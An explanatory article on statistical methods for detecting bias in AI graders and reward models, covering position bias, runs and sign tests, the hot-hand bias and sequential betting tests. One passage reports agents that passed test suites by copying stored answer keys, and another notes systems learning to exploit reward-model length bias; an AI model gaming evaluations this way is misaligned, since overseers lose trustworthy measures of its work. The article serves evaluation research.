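# Testing AI graders and reward models for bias from streaks of outcomes

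## Graders, reward models and what counts as bias

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that gives a verdict or a score on another AI system's output. Researchers often call it an LLM judge. Developers use graders because people cannot read every answer that a busy product or a long training process produces. A reward model gives answers numerical scores during training, and the training procedure adjusts the AI system so that its answers earn higher scores. Either kind of model can have a bias, a systematic tendency to score on something other than the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a grader may favour long answers, or whichever answer comes first. Such a bias distorts rankings of AI systems based on the scores, and a system trained with a biased reward model learns to produce the kind of answers that the bias favours.

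A single score rarely reveals a bias, so testers look at sequences of outcomes. If a grader passes ten answers in a row, or picks the first of two answers ten times in a row, this streak of identical outcomes looks suspicious. Statistical tests measure how suspicious a streak is, but every such test depends on an assumption about how an unbiased grader would have scored the same material.

### What graders and reward models return

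Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as any logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance, so a few lines of code would qualify. Bias testing mostly concerns model-based graders, which the guide describes as flexible but non-deterministic and in need of calibration against human graders.

The developer gives such a grader a prompt containing the task, the answer, the scoring instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and the grader returns a verdict that a program can read. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a service that OpenAI is phasing out, has an example in which the grader returns 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 0.5 turns the number into a pass or a fail. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses this number as the reward for training a model.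 The service replaces every non-numeric output with 0, so a streak of zeros can come from a formatting fault unrelated to the answers.

An outcome can be a pass or fail, a choice between two answers, or a number. The form alone affects how often outcomes repeat. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three graders scored the same 15,406 answers in several formats. Two answers drawn at random received the same outcome 50 to 58% of the time with accept or reject, 24 to 30% with a 1–5 rating, and 10 to 14% with a 0–100 score. On the 0–100 scale, the graders used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values and mostly gave multiples of five. Five equal outcomes in a row are therefore common with pass or fail and rare with a 0–100 score, even when the grader and the answers are the same.

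A reward model produces only numbers, and the numbers have an odd property. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, describes a typical case. Its developers took a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result on pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same question have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

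P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers get equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that probability to 73%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 1,000 to every reward would not change any prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore says that the absolute reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. Nothing in the training fixes where zero lies, so ten rewards above zero in a row show nothing about the answers or the reward model.

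### Bias and what resembles it

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, treat bias as a systematic deviation from an ideal judgment that stems from factors outside the rubric, the list of criteria the grader should apply. The ideal judgment is the one the same grader would have given without those factors, whether or not that judgment is correct. Li et al. (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a more practical definition, under which a grader is biased if its judgment changes when someone alters the input in a bias-related way, such as by padding an answer.

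These definitions can give different results. If a grader gives every piece of work one point too many, changing the wording, length or order will not reveal the error, but comparing its scores with an expert's will. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found leniency this way. A grader gave a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its idiomatic style, although the program never released the memory it allocated and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1. Wahi calls leniency "not noise but a consistent direction of error", but he reports individual cases, which cannot show how common leniency is.

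The best-known bias in reward models is toward long answers, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes often get high scores regardless of how helpful they are. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), long answers are overrepresented among those that annotators chose, so a reward model can learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. The same paper cautions that suppressing length across the board can remove informative content, so a correlation between length and score does not by itself prove bias. Graders can also favour particular values regardless of the text, which *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) calls "scoring bias". This preference alone would produce repeated scores.

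Unlike bias, random error has no direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two graders compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The order of the answers varied between repeats, so position may have caused some of these differences. Taking the majority verdict over repeated comparisons reduces random error. On average, eleven repeats were enough for the majority to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't remove bias, because a grader that favours long answers will also favour them in the majority vote.

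Serial dependence is the influence of earlier items or verdicts on the next verdict. Developers often put many items into one prompt to save money, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how this affects verdicts in *Judged in Company*. In one example, a small language model graded a student's one-sentence biology answer as correct when it stood alone, as partly correct in two random batches of 25 answers, and as correct again in a third batch. When Xie and Alanwar replaced verdicts that a model had already written with different ones, some of the later verdicts changed. If one pass makes the next more likely, passes can cluster into streaks even when the grader passes no more answers overall than it should.

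Drift is a change over time, either in how a grader scores or in how good the graded system is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several graders score a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals. The open model Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations between versions 3.5 and 3.6, and because the proposals were the same, the change must have been in the grader. With a live product, the cause is less certain. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that a falling average score may mean the product got worse or the grader changed to a new version.

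### Why a streak needs a reference

A grader may give ten passes in a row simply because all ten answers were good. If the graded system gives a good answer 95% of the time, independently from one question to the next, and the grader makes no mistakes, the probability of ten straight passes is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Zhang and Yang found a grader that had stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad. The updated Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. The probability that ten proposals drawn at random from that pool would all receive that score is about 0.93^10, or 48%. A sound grader scoring a strong system therefore produces much the same streaks as a broken grader scoring proposals of mixed quality.

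A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate, but the pass rate still depends on both how good the answers are and how the grader treats them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a grader that wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. If 90% of the answers are good, this grader passes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of them. A grader that makes no errors also passes 84% if 84% of the answers are good. A grader that passes every answer has a pass rate of 100%, however many of the answers are good.

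Problems outside the grader can also cause streaks. Wahi describes agents that passed every case in a test suite by finding and copying stored answer keys; in a clean re-run, the pass rate fell steeply. In another incident, a program could not parse the grader's output and silently entered a 3 on every scale. Anthropic advises developers that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

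A test for bias needs a reference outside the scores for what an unbiased grader would do. Testers can randomise the order in which the grader sees the answers, so that chance determines how often each position should win. They can also present paired versions of one answer that differ only in a feature that should not affect the score, or compare the grader's scores with human labels for the same items.

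### The two slots

Randomizing the order of answers gives the simplest baseline. A grader reads a question and two answers, X and Y, and must choose the better one. Before each comparison, a fair coin flip decides which answer goes first. For this test, a grader is unbiased if its choice between X and Y does not depend on their order. An unbiased grader chooses the answer shown first with probability one half, whatever the quality of the answers.

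The reason takes a line of arithmetic. Say the grader chooses X with probability p wherever X stands. Half the time the coin puts X first, and the first slot wins with probability p. The other half of the time Y stands first, and the first slot wins with probability 1 − p. The total is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

and p has cancelled. If X is a brilliant essay and Y is gibberish, p is 1, and the first slot wins exactly when the coin puts X there. The unknown quality of the answers, which made ten passes impossible to interpret, no longer matters. Earlier comparisons do not matter either, because each toss is independent of everything that came before it. If the grader may also declare a tie, the one-half applies to the comparisons that have a winner.

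A biased grader breaks the cancellation. Suppose it chooses X with probability 0.8 when X comes first and 0.6 when X comes second. The first slot then wins ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 60% of the time. The excess over one half is always half the difference between those two probabilities. If X is so much better that it always wins from either slot, the difference is zero and the test can't detect the bias, so closely matched answers make a more sensitive test. Even if the first slot wins half the time, the grader might still be biased, favouring the first slot on some questions and the second on others.

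Gondara and colleagues tried one tournament format in which the answer listed earlier always took the first slot, instead of a coin flip deciding the order. On questions with four candidate answers, one grader selected the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time and another selected the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time. Without a position effect, either figure would be 25%. To attribute the difference to position, Gondara and colleagues had to check, using scores from GPT-4, that listing order had almost nothing to do with quality, a check that a coin flip would have made unnecessary.

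*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a short program that tosses a coin before every comparison to decide which answer goes in which slot, then converts the winning slot back into the winning answer. This protects the ranking of the answers, since neither gets the favoured slot more often in the long run, but it leaves the grader as biased as before. The program returns only the winning answer, so anyone who wants to test for slot bias has to save the result of the toss as well.

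A test's null hypothesis is the claim it is designed to refute. In the two-slot example, the null hypothesis is that the first slot wins each comparison with probability one half, independently of the earlier ones. Suppose a tester plans 100 comparisons and decides beforehand to report a bias towards the first slot if it wins at least 59 of them. A fair coin lands heads at least 59 times in 100 tosses about 4.4% of the time, so the tester has about a 4.4% chance of reporting bias when the null hypothesis is true. This probability is the test's false-alarm rate. Testers choose the highest false-alarm rate they will allow in advance and call it α. A common choice is 5%, and this test is within that limit.

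Power is the probability that a test detects a bias that is present, and it increases with the size of the bias. The 59-win rule has a power of about 62% against a grader that picks the first slot 60% of the time, but only about 7% against one that picks it 51% of the time, which is barely above the false-alarm rate. When a test has low power, failing to detect a bias is weak evidence that the grader is fair.

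A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed outcomes. If a biased grader picks the first slot 60% of the time and an unbiased one picks it 50% of the time, each first-slot win is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the bias hypothesis, and each second-slot win is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. If the comparisons are independent, the tester multiplies these factors over the whole record. Sixty first-slot wins and forty second-slot wins give 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, so the record is about 7.5 times as probable if the grader has this bias as it is if the grader has none. The odds that the grader is biased also depend on how plausible a bias was beforehand. Multiplication ignores order, so under these two hypotheses sixty first-slot wins in one streak are as strong evidence of bias as sixty scattered through the record.

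## What a streak of equal outcomes can show

The order of the verdicts is informative only when one verdict influences the next or the grader's slot preference changes along the way. The sign test counts wins, while the runs test takes order into account by counting streaks. Both tests work when the tester fixes the number of verdicts in advance, but a tester who checks again after every new verdict needs a sequential test.

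### Counting wins and counting streaks

Suppose a grader compares 21 pairs of answers, and a fresh coin flip decides the order of each pair. Write + when the first slot wins and − when the second slot wins:

+ + + + − − − + + + − + + + + + + − − − −

The first slot won 13 times and the second slot 8 times. The sign test, a use of the binomial distribution, gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. If n comparisons have a winner and the more successful slot won k of them, with k above n/2, then

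p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in favour of the other slot. This p is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A tester with an α of 5% reports bias when p is 0.05 or less. Here p = 2 × 401,930 / 2,097,152, or about 0.38, so the counts give no reason to suspect the grader.

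The Wald–Wolfowitz runs test, which the statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz devised, counts streaks, including streaks of length one. The record above has six, with lengths 4, 3, 3, 1, 6 and 4. If the outcomes are independent and the probability of a plus stays constant, every ordering of the 13 pluses and 8 minuses is equally likely. For a pluses and b minuses, this gives

expected number of streaks = 1 + 2ab / (a + b)

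variance = 2ab(2ab − a − b) / [(a + b)² × (a + b − 1)]

With 13 of one outcome and 8 of the other, the expected number of streaks is 10.9, with a variance of 4.41 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Six streaks is 4.9 fewer than expected, or about 2.3 standard deviations below (z ≈ −2.3). On a normal curve, a deviation at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 2%.

The normal curve is only an approximation. *Methods and formulas for Runs Test*, from the documentation for the statistics program Minitab, describes it as quite good when there are at least ten outcomes of each kind, but this record has only eight minuses. The p-value can also be calculated exactly. Of the 203,490 ways to order 13 pluses and 8 minuses, 3,675 (1.8%) have six streaks or fewer. Doubling that percentage to allow for too many streaks as well gives a p-value of 3.6%, still below 5%.

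The two tests give different results because the runs test treats the 13–8 split as fixed and checks only the order of the verdicts. If a grader picks the first slot at a constant rate, whether 60% or 90%, and its verdicts are independent, all orderings of the resulting record are equally likely. The runs test therefore can't detect a constant preference, however strong. If the first slot wins all of 100 comparisons, the record has one streak, exactly what the formula predicts for 100 pluses and no minuses, but the sign test would overwhelmingly reject the null hypothesis. If 20 verdicts alternate perfectly between the slots, the sign test gives a p-value of 1 because the split is even, while the runs test gives a z of about 4.1 because there are 20 streaks and the expected number is 11.

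A coin decided the order of each pair, so if luck doesn't explain why the 21 verdicts form so few streaks, the grader has a slot preference that changes. It might lean towards whichever slot it chose last. Or, if the questions were grouped by subject, it might favour the first slot on programming questions and the second on history questions.

A shortage of streaks among passes and fails is harder to interpret, because the order of the questions can also cause it. Suppose a test set starts with 50 easy questions, on which 90% of the answers are good, and ends with 50 hard ones, on which half are good. A grader that makes no mistakes will produce about 35 streaks on average. The formula predicts 43 for 70 passes and 30 fails, which is about two standard deviations more. Shuffling the answers before grading rules out this explanation.

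### How often chance produces a long streak

The probability that the next eight fair verdicts all go to the same slot is 2 × (1/2)^8 = 1/128, or 0.8%. A tester who announces this test in advance and then sees eight equal verdicts has fairly strong evidence of bias. Finding eight equal verdicts in a row somewhere in a record of 200 is much weaker evidence, because the streak could have started at any of 193 places.

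The exact probability comes from counting the sequences that have no such streak. Let f(n) be the number of sequences of n tosses in which every streak is shorter than eight. The last streak in such a sequence has a length between one and seven, and removing it leaves a shorter sequence of the same kind, so

f(n) = f(n−1) + f(n−2) + … + f(n−7) for n of 8 or more

with f(n) = 2^n for n from 1 to 7. The probability of at least one streak of eight or more in 200 tosses is 1 − f(200)/2^200, which is about 54%. The same method gives the other probabilities for a fair coin:

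| Longest streak is at least | 20 verdicts | 200 verdicts | 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 54% | 98% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 62% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 5% | 22% |

Passes and fails are rarely equally likely. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of passing, a record of 200 verdicts has about a 58% chance of containing 30 passes in a row.

Most people expect fewer streaks than chance produces. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) describes experiments in which people predicting a series of independent outcomes underestimated the probability of streaks. The clustering illusion is the related tendency to take random clusters as signs of a cause. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about which districts German missiles were hitting, but a later analysis found that the impacts were scattered almost at random.

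Someone who notices a streak while scrolling through old verdicts has in effect tested every starting point, and usually several streak lengths and kinds of outcome too, so the 1/128 probability doesn't apply. The streak is still a decent reason to test the grader, provided the test uses new verdicts. For example, a tester who notices eight first-slot wins in a row can run a sign test on only the next 100 comparisons.

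Testing many graders creates a similar problem. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when all ten null hypotheses are true. To keep that probability at α for m independent tests, a tester can use the stricter threshold 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) for each. For ten graders and an α of 5%, the threshold is 0.51%. A streak of eight from a stated starting point, which has a 0.78% probability under the null hypothesis, would no longer count as significant.

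### Streak rules from industry

Factories have used streaks to monitor production for decades. An engineer plots a measurement over time on a control chart, which has a centre line at the process mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. The Western Electric Company's rules, from a 1956 handbook, call for an investigation after any of the following:

- one point beyond three standard deviations from the centre
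- two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations on the same side
- four out of five successive points beyond one standard deviation on the same side
- eight successive points on the same side of the centre line

NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, shows that using all the rules together produces more false alarms. When nothing has changed, the three-standard-deviation rule alone produces a false alarm every 371 points on average, and the full set produces one every 91.75 points. The eight-in-a-row rule alone would produce one about every 255 points, since a fair coin takes 2^8 − 1 tosses on average to produce eight equal outcomes in a row.

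Whether that is tolerable depends on what each point represents. If a developer plots a grader's average score once a day, the full set of rules will raise a false alarm about every three months. If the developer plots every score and the grader returns 2,000 a day, the rules will raise about 22 a day. These figures assume independent, normally distributed measurements with a known mean and standard deviation, but many graders' scores are far from normally distributed.

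With a fixed rule, the probability of at least one false alarm rises as the chart gets longer. In *Sense and sensibility*, an assessment of chart rules for hospitals, Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018) note that this is why the Western Electric rules are recommended for charts of 20 to 30 points. They also advise choosing the rules before collecting data.

Another option is to let the cut-off grow with the length of the record. The longest streak in n fair coin tosses averages about log₂(n), and Anhøj and Olesen (2014), in *Run Charts Revisited*, count a streak as a signal only if it is longer than log₂(n) + 3, rounded to the nearest whole number. The cut-off is then 7 for 20 points, 9 for 50 and 10 for 100. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% at every length. Exact calculation for a fair coin gives rates between 2% and 8% for records of 10 to 100 points, with jumps wherever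 rounding raises the cut-off by one. *Joint distribution for number of crossings and longest run*, which derives exact probabilities for such rules, also notes that their error rates do not change quite steadily with length.

Small differences between rules greatly change the number of false signals. *Diagnostic Value of Run Chart Analysis* compared three published sets of rules on 1,000 simulated charts of 24 points in which nothing had changed. They gave 73, 99 and 466 false signals. The set that gave 466 is named after Perla, who treats six points in a row as a shift, according to Anhøj and Olesen. About 29% of sequences of 24 fair tosses contain a streak of six or more. The remaining false signals presumably came from other rules in the set and from estimating the centre line from only 12 points.

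Anhøj and Olesen pair their streak limit with a limit on crossings, the number of times the record changes from one side of the centre to the other. The crossings rule flags a record of 21 outcomes if it has fewer than six crossings. It flags the 21 verdicts above, which have five, even though their longest streak of six is within the limit of seven. The rule resembles the runs test, but it assumes that each side has a probability of one half, so a constant preference for one slot can trigger it. If the first slot wins 80% of the time, the verdict changes slot in only 32% of successive pairs, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader.

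If a tester sets the centre line at the median of the scores being tested, half of them will lie above it even if the grader is always too lenient, so the grader will look normal. With a centre line from an earlier period, the tester can detect a change since then, but not leniency that was already present.

Counting the outcomes on each side is a more powerful test for a constant preference than looking for streaks. Anhøj and Olesen simulated charts of 20 points whose mean was one standard deviation above the centre line, so that 84% of points fell above it. The streak rule signalled on about 70% of these charts. A sign test that reports bias when at least 15 of the 20 points fall on one side would detect the same preference about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, compared with 5% for the streak rule.

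### The pass rate after a pass

To find out whether passes encourage more passes, a tester might measure the share of passes among verdicts that come right after a pass. Even if the verdicts are independent, this share is on average lower than the overall pass rate. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that in a finite record of independent outcomes with a constant probability of success, the expected share of successes after a success is lower than that probability.

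Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the effect. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In six of the sequences at least one toss follows a head. The average share over those six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

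The tosses are still independent. Across the whole table, eight tosses follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average is 5/12 rather than 1/2 because it gives each sequence equal weight, however many of its tosses follow a head. HHH has two such tosses, both heads, but it counts the same as HTH, which has only one, a tail.

If a record of n tosses contains m heads, the toss after any one of those heads is among the other n − 1 tosses, of which m − 1 are heads. The share of heads after a head is therefore (m − 1)/(n − 1) on average, slightly below m/n unless every toss is a head. For a batch of 25 independent verdicts with a true pass rate of 50%, the expected pass rate after a pass is about 48%.

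Longer streaks make the bias worse. In 100 fair tosses, the expected share of heads is about 46% after three heads in a row, 41% after four and 35% after five. A tester who saw these figures for a grader might conclude that it becomes less likely to pass an answer after a run of passes, even though its verdicts are independent. The bias can also hide real dependence. If passing three answers in a row makes the grader more likely to pass the next one, the measured increase will be too small and may disappear.

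In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested whether basketball players have a "hot hand", a higher chance of scoring after several successful shots. They had 26 university players take about 100 shots each, from distances where each player would make roughly half. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that belief in the hot hand was an illusion.

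Miller and Sanjurjo showed that the bias alone would make a player with no hot hand appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. When they corrected each player's figures, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. The correction matters more for short records because the bias is larger. In a later experiment with only 40 shots per player, the bias was about 20 points, and correcting for it changed the difference from −2 to +18.

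Miller and Sanjurjo conclude that the hot hand is real. Ritzwoller and Romano accept the bias but draw a narrower conclusion from the 1985 data. After allowing for the number of players tested, they find consistent evidence of streakiness in only one of the 26, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18. They calculate that the controlled experiments were too small to detect hot hands of a plausible size, so the lack of evidence for the other players is only weak evidence that they had no hot hand.

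### Shuffling the record

A permutation test avoids the bias. It works as follows for a tester who wants to know whether a grader is more likely to pass an answer after three passes than after three fails:

1. Calculate the difference between the two pass rates with the verdicts in their original order.
2. Shuffle the same verdicts at random and calculate the difference again. Repeat this several thousand times.
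3. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.

If the verdicts are independent and the pass rate is constant, every order of the same verdicts is equally likely. Every shuffled record has the same length and number of passes as the original, so the bias affects the comparison records in the same way, and the tester needs no separate correction. Ritzwoller and Romano prove the stronger result that, when the outcomes are independent but the pass rate is unknown, any test whose false-alarm rate is exactly α must be a permutation test. In their simulations of 100 fair tosses, a conventional test of the same difference that ignored the bias had a false-alarm rate of only 2% instead of the nominal 5%, which gives up power for no benefit.

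The exact calculation for the runs test was already a permutation test. Its statistic was the number of streaks, and it used all 203,490 orderings instead of a random sample. The conditional pass rate gives a similar result for that record. A plus follows a plus 10 times out of 13, or 77%. This should be compared with the average over shuffles, (13 − 1)/(21 − 1) = 60%, which is slightly below the overall share of pluses, 62%. Miller and Sanjurjo note that for streaks of length one, the runs test and the conditional test are roughly the same test.

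A tester can estimate the size of the dependence by subtracting the average difference over the shuffles from the original difference. Ritzwoller and Romano show that this estimate is unbiased when the verdicts are independent. Miller and Sanjurjo mention another option for a tester who can collect more data. The tester keeps grading until, say, 200 verdicts have followed a streak of three passes, instead of stopping after a fixed number of answers. The share of passes among those 200 is an unbiased estimate of the chance of a pass after such a streak.

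Shuffling alone doesn't correct for trying streaks of two, three, four and five and then reporting the most striking result. The tester should either choose the streak length beforehand or repeat the whole search in every shuffle, comparing the largest standardised difference in the original record with the largest in each shuffled record.

Detecting dependence after long streaks also takes a lot of data, because few verdicts follow such a streak. For 100 independent verdicts with a pass rate of one half, Ritzwoller and Romano's formula gives a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for the difference between the pass rates after three straight passes and after three straight fails. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% power and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% would take roughly 2,500 verdicts. A non-significant result from a few hundred verdicts is therefore weak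 evidence of independence.

A significant result shows that the order of the verdicts matters, but the cause could still be the answers, a change in the grader, or the influence of earlier verdicts. Experimenters have measured that influence directly in both human and AI grading. If the record combines batches or subjects with different pass rates, the tester should shuffle within each one so that the differences between them don't look like dependence between verdicts. A permutation test on order cannot detect constant leniency, because shuffling doesn't change the number of passes. For example, if a grader passes every answer, every shuffle produces the same record.

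## Sequential tests that may stop at any time

After 17 of the 21 verdicts in the previous section's record, the first slot had won 13 times and the second slot 4 times. A sign test at that point gives p = 0.049, so a tester who ran the test after every verdict at α = 5% would have stopped there and reported bias. After all 21 verdicts, the same test gives p = 0.38. A tester who stops when the result looks convincing needs a false-alarm rate that covers every point at which they might stop.

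### Repeated looks

If each verdict is a fair coin flip, a sign test run once after 20 verdicts has a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, by exact count. If the tester instead runs it after each of the 20 verdicts and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less, the rate is 10.7%. The rate is higher because many records that look even after 20 verdicts looked lopsided after 6, 9 or 17.

Less frequent checks also raise the false-alarm rate. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation for clinical trials in which ten unadjusted looks at the accumulating data raised a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. A stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brought the overall rate back to 5%. This requires planning the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

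If a test with a fixed cut-off can be checked any number of times, a false alarm is eventually certain. A tester might look after 100 verdicts, then 10,000, then 1,000,000, and so on without end. Nearly all the data are new at each look, so each adds an almost independent 5% chance of a false alarm. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) cites for this result, the excess of heads in n fair tosses keeps returning to nearly √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations. That quantity grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the excess eventually passes 1.96 standard deviations or any other fixed cut-off. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) likewise concludes that no constant significance requirement can work for a test of unlimited length.

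Simulations show the same problem at realistic sample sizes. One simulation, in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), closely resembles the two-slot test. Simulated respondents chose between two profiles at random, and the researchers tested for an effect every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values gave a false-alarm rate far above 5%, while p-values designed for continuous monitoring kept it below 5%. Yet Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, found at least one software package for online experiments that could automatically stop at the first significant result.

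### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald, co-inventor of the runs test, published a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every outcome. It compares two exact hypotheses. Suppose that an unbiased grader picks the first slot with probability 0.5 and a biased one picks it with probability 0.7, independently each time. The tester keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

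- a first-slot verdict adds ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336
- a second-slot verdict subtracts 0.511, because ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511

The tester declares the grader biased when the score reaches an upper boundary and unbiased when it reaches a lower one. While the score is between the boundaries, the tester collects another verdict.

The boundaries follow from the error rates that the tester will accept. Let α be 0.05 and let the miss rate β, the probability of declaring the biased grader unbiased, be 0.1. Suppose the test reports bias when the likelihood ratio reaches A. Every record that ends this way is then at least A times as probable for the biased grader as for the unbiased one. Adding up all such records gives

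P(report bias, if the grader is biased) ≥ A × P(report bias, if the grader is unbiased)

With the intended error rates, this reads 0.9 ≥ A × 0.05, so A can be at most 18. The same argument for the lower boundary gives a ratio of at least 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Wald used these limits themselves as boundaries. On the logarithmic scale,

upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 18 = 2.89

lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln 0.105 = −2.25

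Nine first-slot verdicts in a row give a score of 3.03 and end Wald's test with a report of bias. Eight give 2.69, which is too low to end it. Five second-slot verdicts in a row end it with a report of no bias toward the first slot. On the record of 21 verdicts, the score peaks at 2.33 after the seventeenth verdict, where the repeated sign test reported bias, and falls to 0.29 by the end. Wald's test would therefore need more data to reach a decision.

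The boundaries are slightly approximate because the score usually jumps a little past a boundary instead of landing on it. An upper boundary of 18 guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/18, or 5.6%, and the overshoot normally makes the actual rate lower.

If the score stopped exactly on a boundary, the test would take an average of 29 comparisons for the biased grader and 23 for the unbiased one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 50. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with false-alarm and miss rates no higher than those of Wald's test needs fewer comparisons on average, whichever hypothesis is true. This is why *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook treatment of sequential testing, calls it a myth that sequential tests must be less effective than fixed-length ones.

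The proof covers graders that pick the first slot exactly 50% or 70% of the time. Testing a grader that picks it 60% of the time takes longer, about 38 comparisons on average by the same approximation. The test will still label the grader biased or unbiased, but neither verdict has a guaranteed error rate.

### Evidence as winnings

The upper half of Wald's test can also be interpreted as a series of bets. A gambler who suspects the grader of favoring the first slot starts with one unit of money. Before each verdict, she bets 40% of her wealth on the first slot at even odds, so a first-slot verdict multiplies her wealth by 1.4 and a second-slot verdict by 0.6. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, so her wealth always equals the likelihood ratio for all the verdicts so far.

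If the grader is unbiased, the bets are fair, because 1.4 and 0.6 average to 1. She can't expect to make money, so great wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis. She reports bias when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%. Nine first-slot verdicts in a row would bring her wealth to 20.7 units. On the record of 21 verdicts, she would have had 10.3 units after the seventeenth verdict and 1.3 at the end.

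The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of ever reaching 1/α in a fair game is at most α. An outline of the proof needs only the fact that expected wealth stays at 1:

1. Let the gambler stop betting as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, or after n verdicts if it never does. Stopping is the same as staking nothing, so her expected final wealth is still 1.
2. If she reached 1/α, her final wealth is at least 1/α. Otherwise it is at least zero, since she never stakes more than she has.
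3. Expected final wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × P(she reached 1/α within n verdicts). Since it equals 1, that probability is at most α.
4. The limit is the same for every n, so it also holds when the game has no end.

The inequality holds across all looks together, so the tester can check after every verdict, stop for any reason, or resume next month from her current wealth. In this example, the actual false-alarm rate is between 3.6% and 5%, because her wealth must be below 28 when it first reaches 20.

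An e-process generalises the gambler's wealth. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. A test that reports bias when the e-process reaches 1/α therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most α.

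The wider definition is useful for the pass and fail records of the previous section, where an unbiased grader has an unknown pass rate. A tester may want to know whether the order of passes and fails is random, whatever that rate is. Shin and colleagues point out that no fair betting game can test this if the gambler sees every outcome. Some e-processes can test it, and they grow without limit for certain kinds of non-random order.

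### What the null hypothesis requires

The bets are fair if, given everything that happened before, the next outcome has a mean of one half. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, prove that this condition is both sufficient and necessary. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a null mean of m, they multiply the wealth at each step by

1 + λ × (outcome − m)

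where λ sets the size and direction of the bet. The gambler must choose λ before seeing the outcome, and can use all the earlier outcomes to do so. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, this gives the factors 1.4 and 0.6. If the conditional mean is always m, wealth stays constant in expectation under any such strategy. If it ever differs from m, some strategy of this kind gains money on average.

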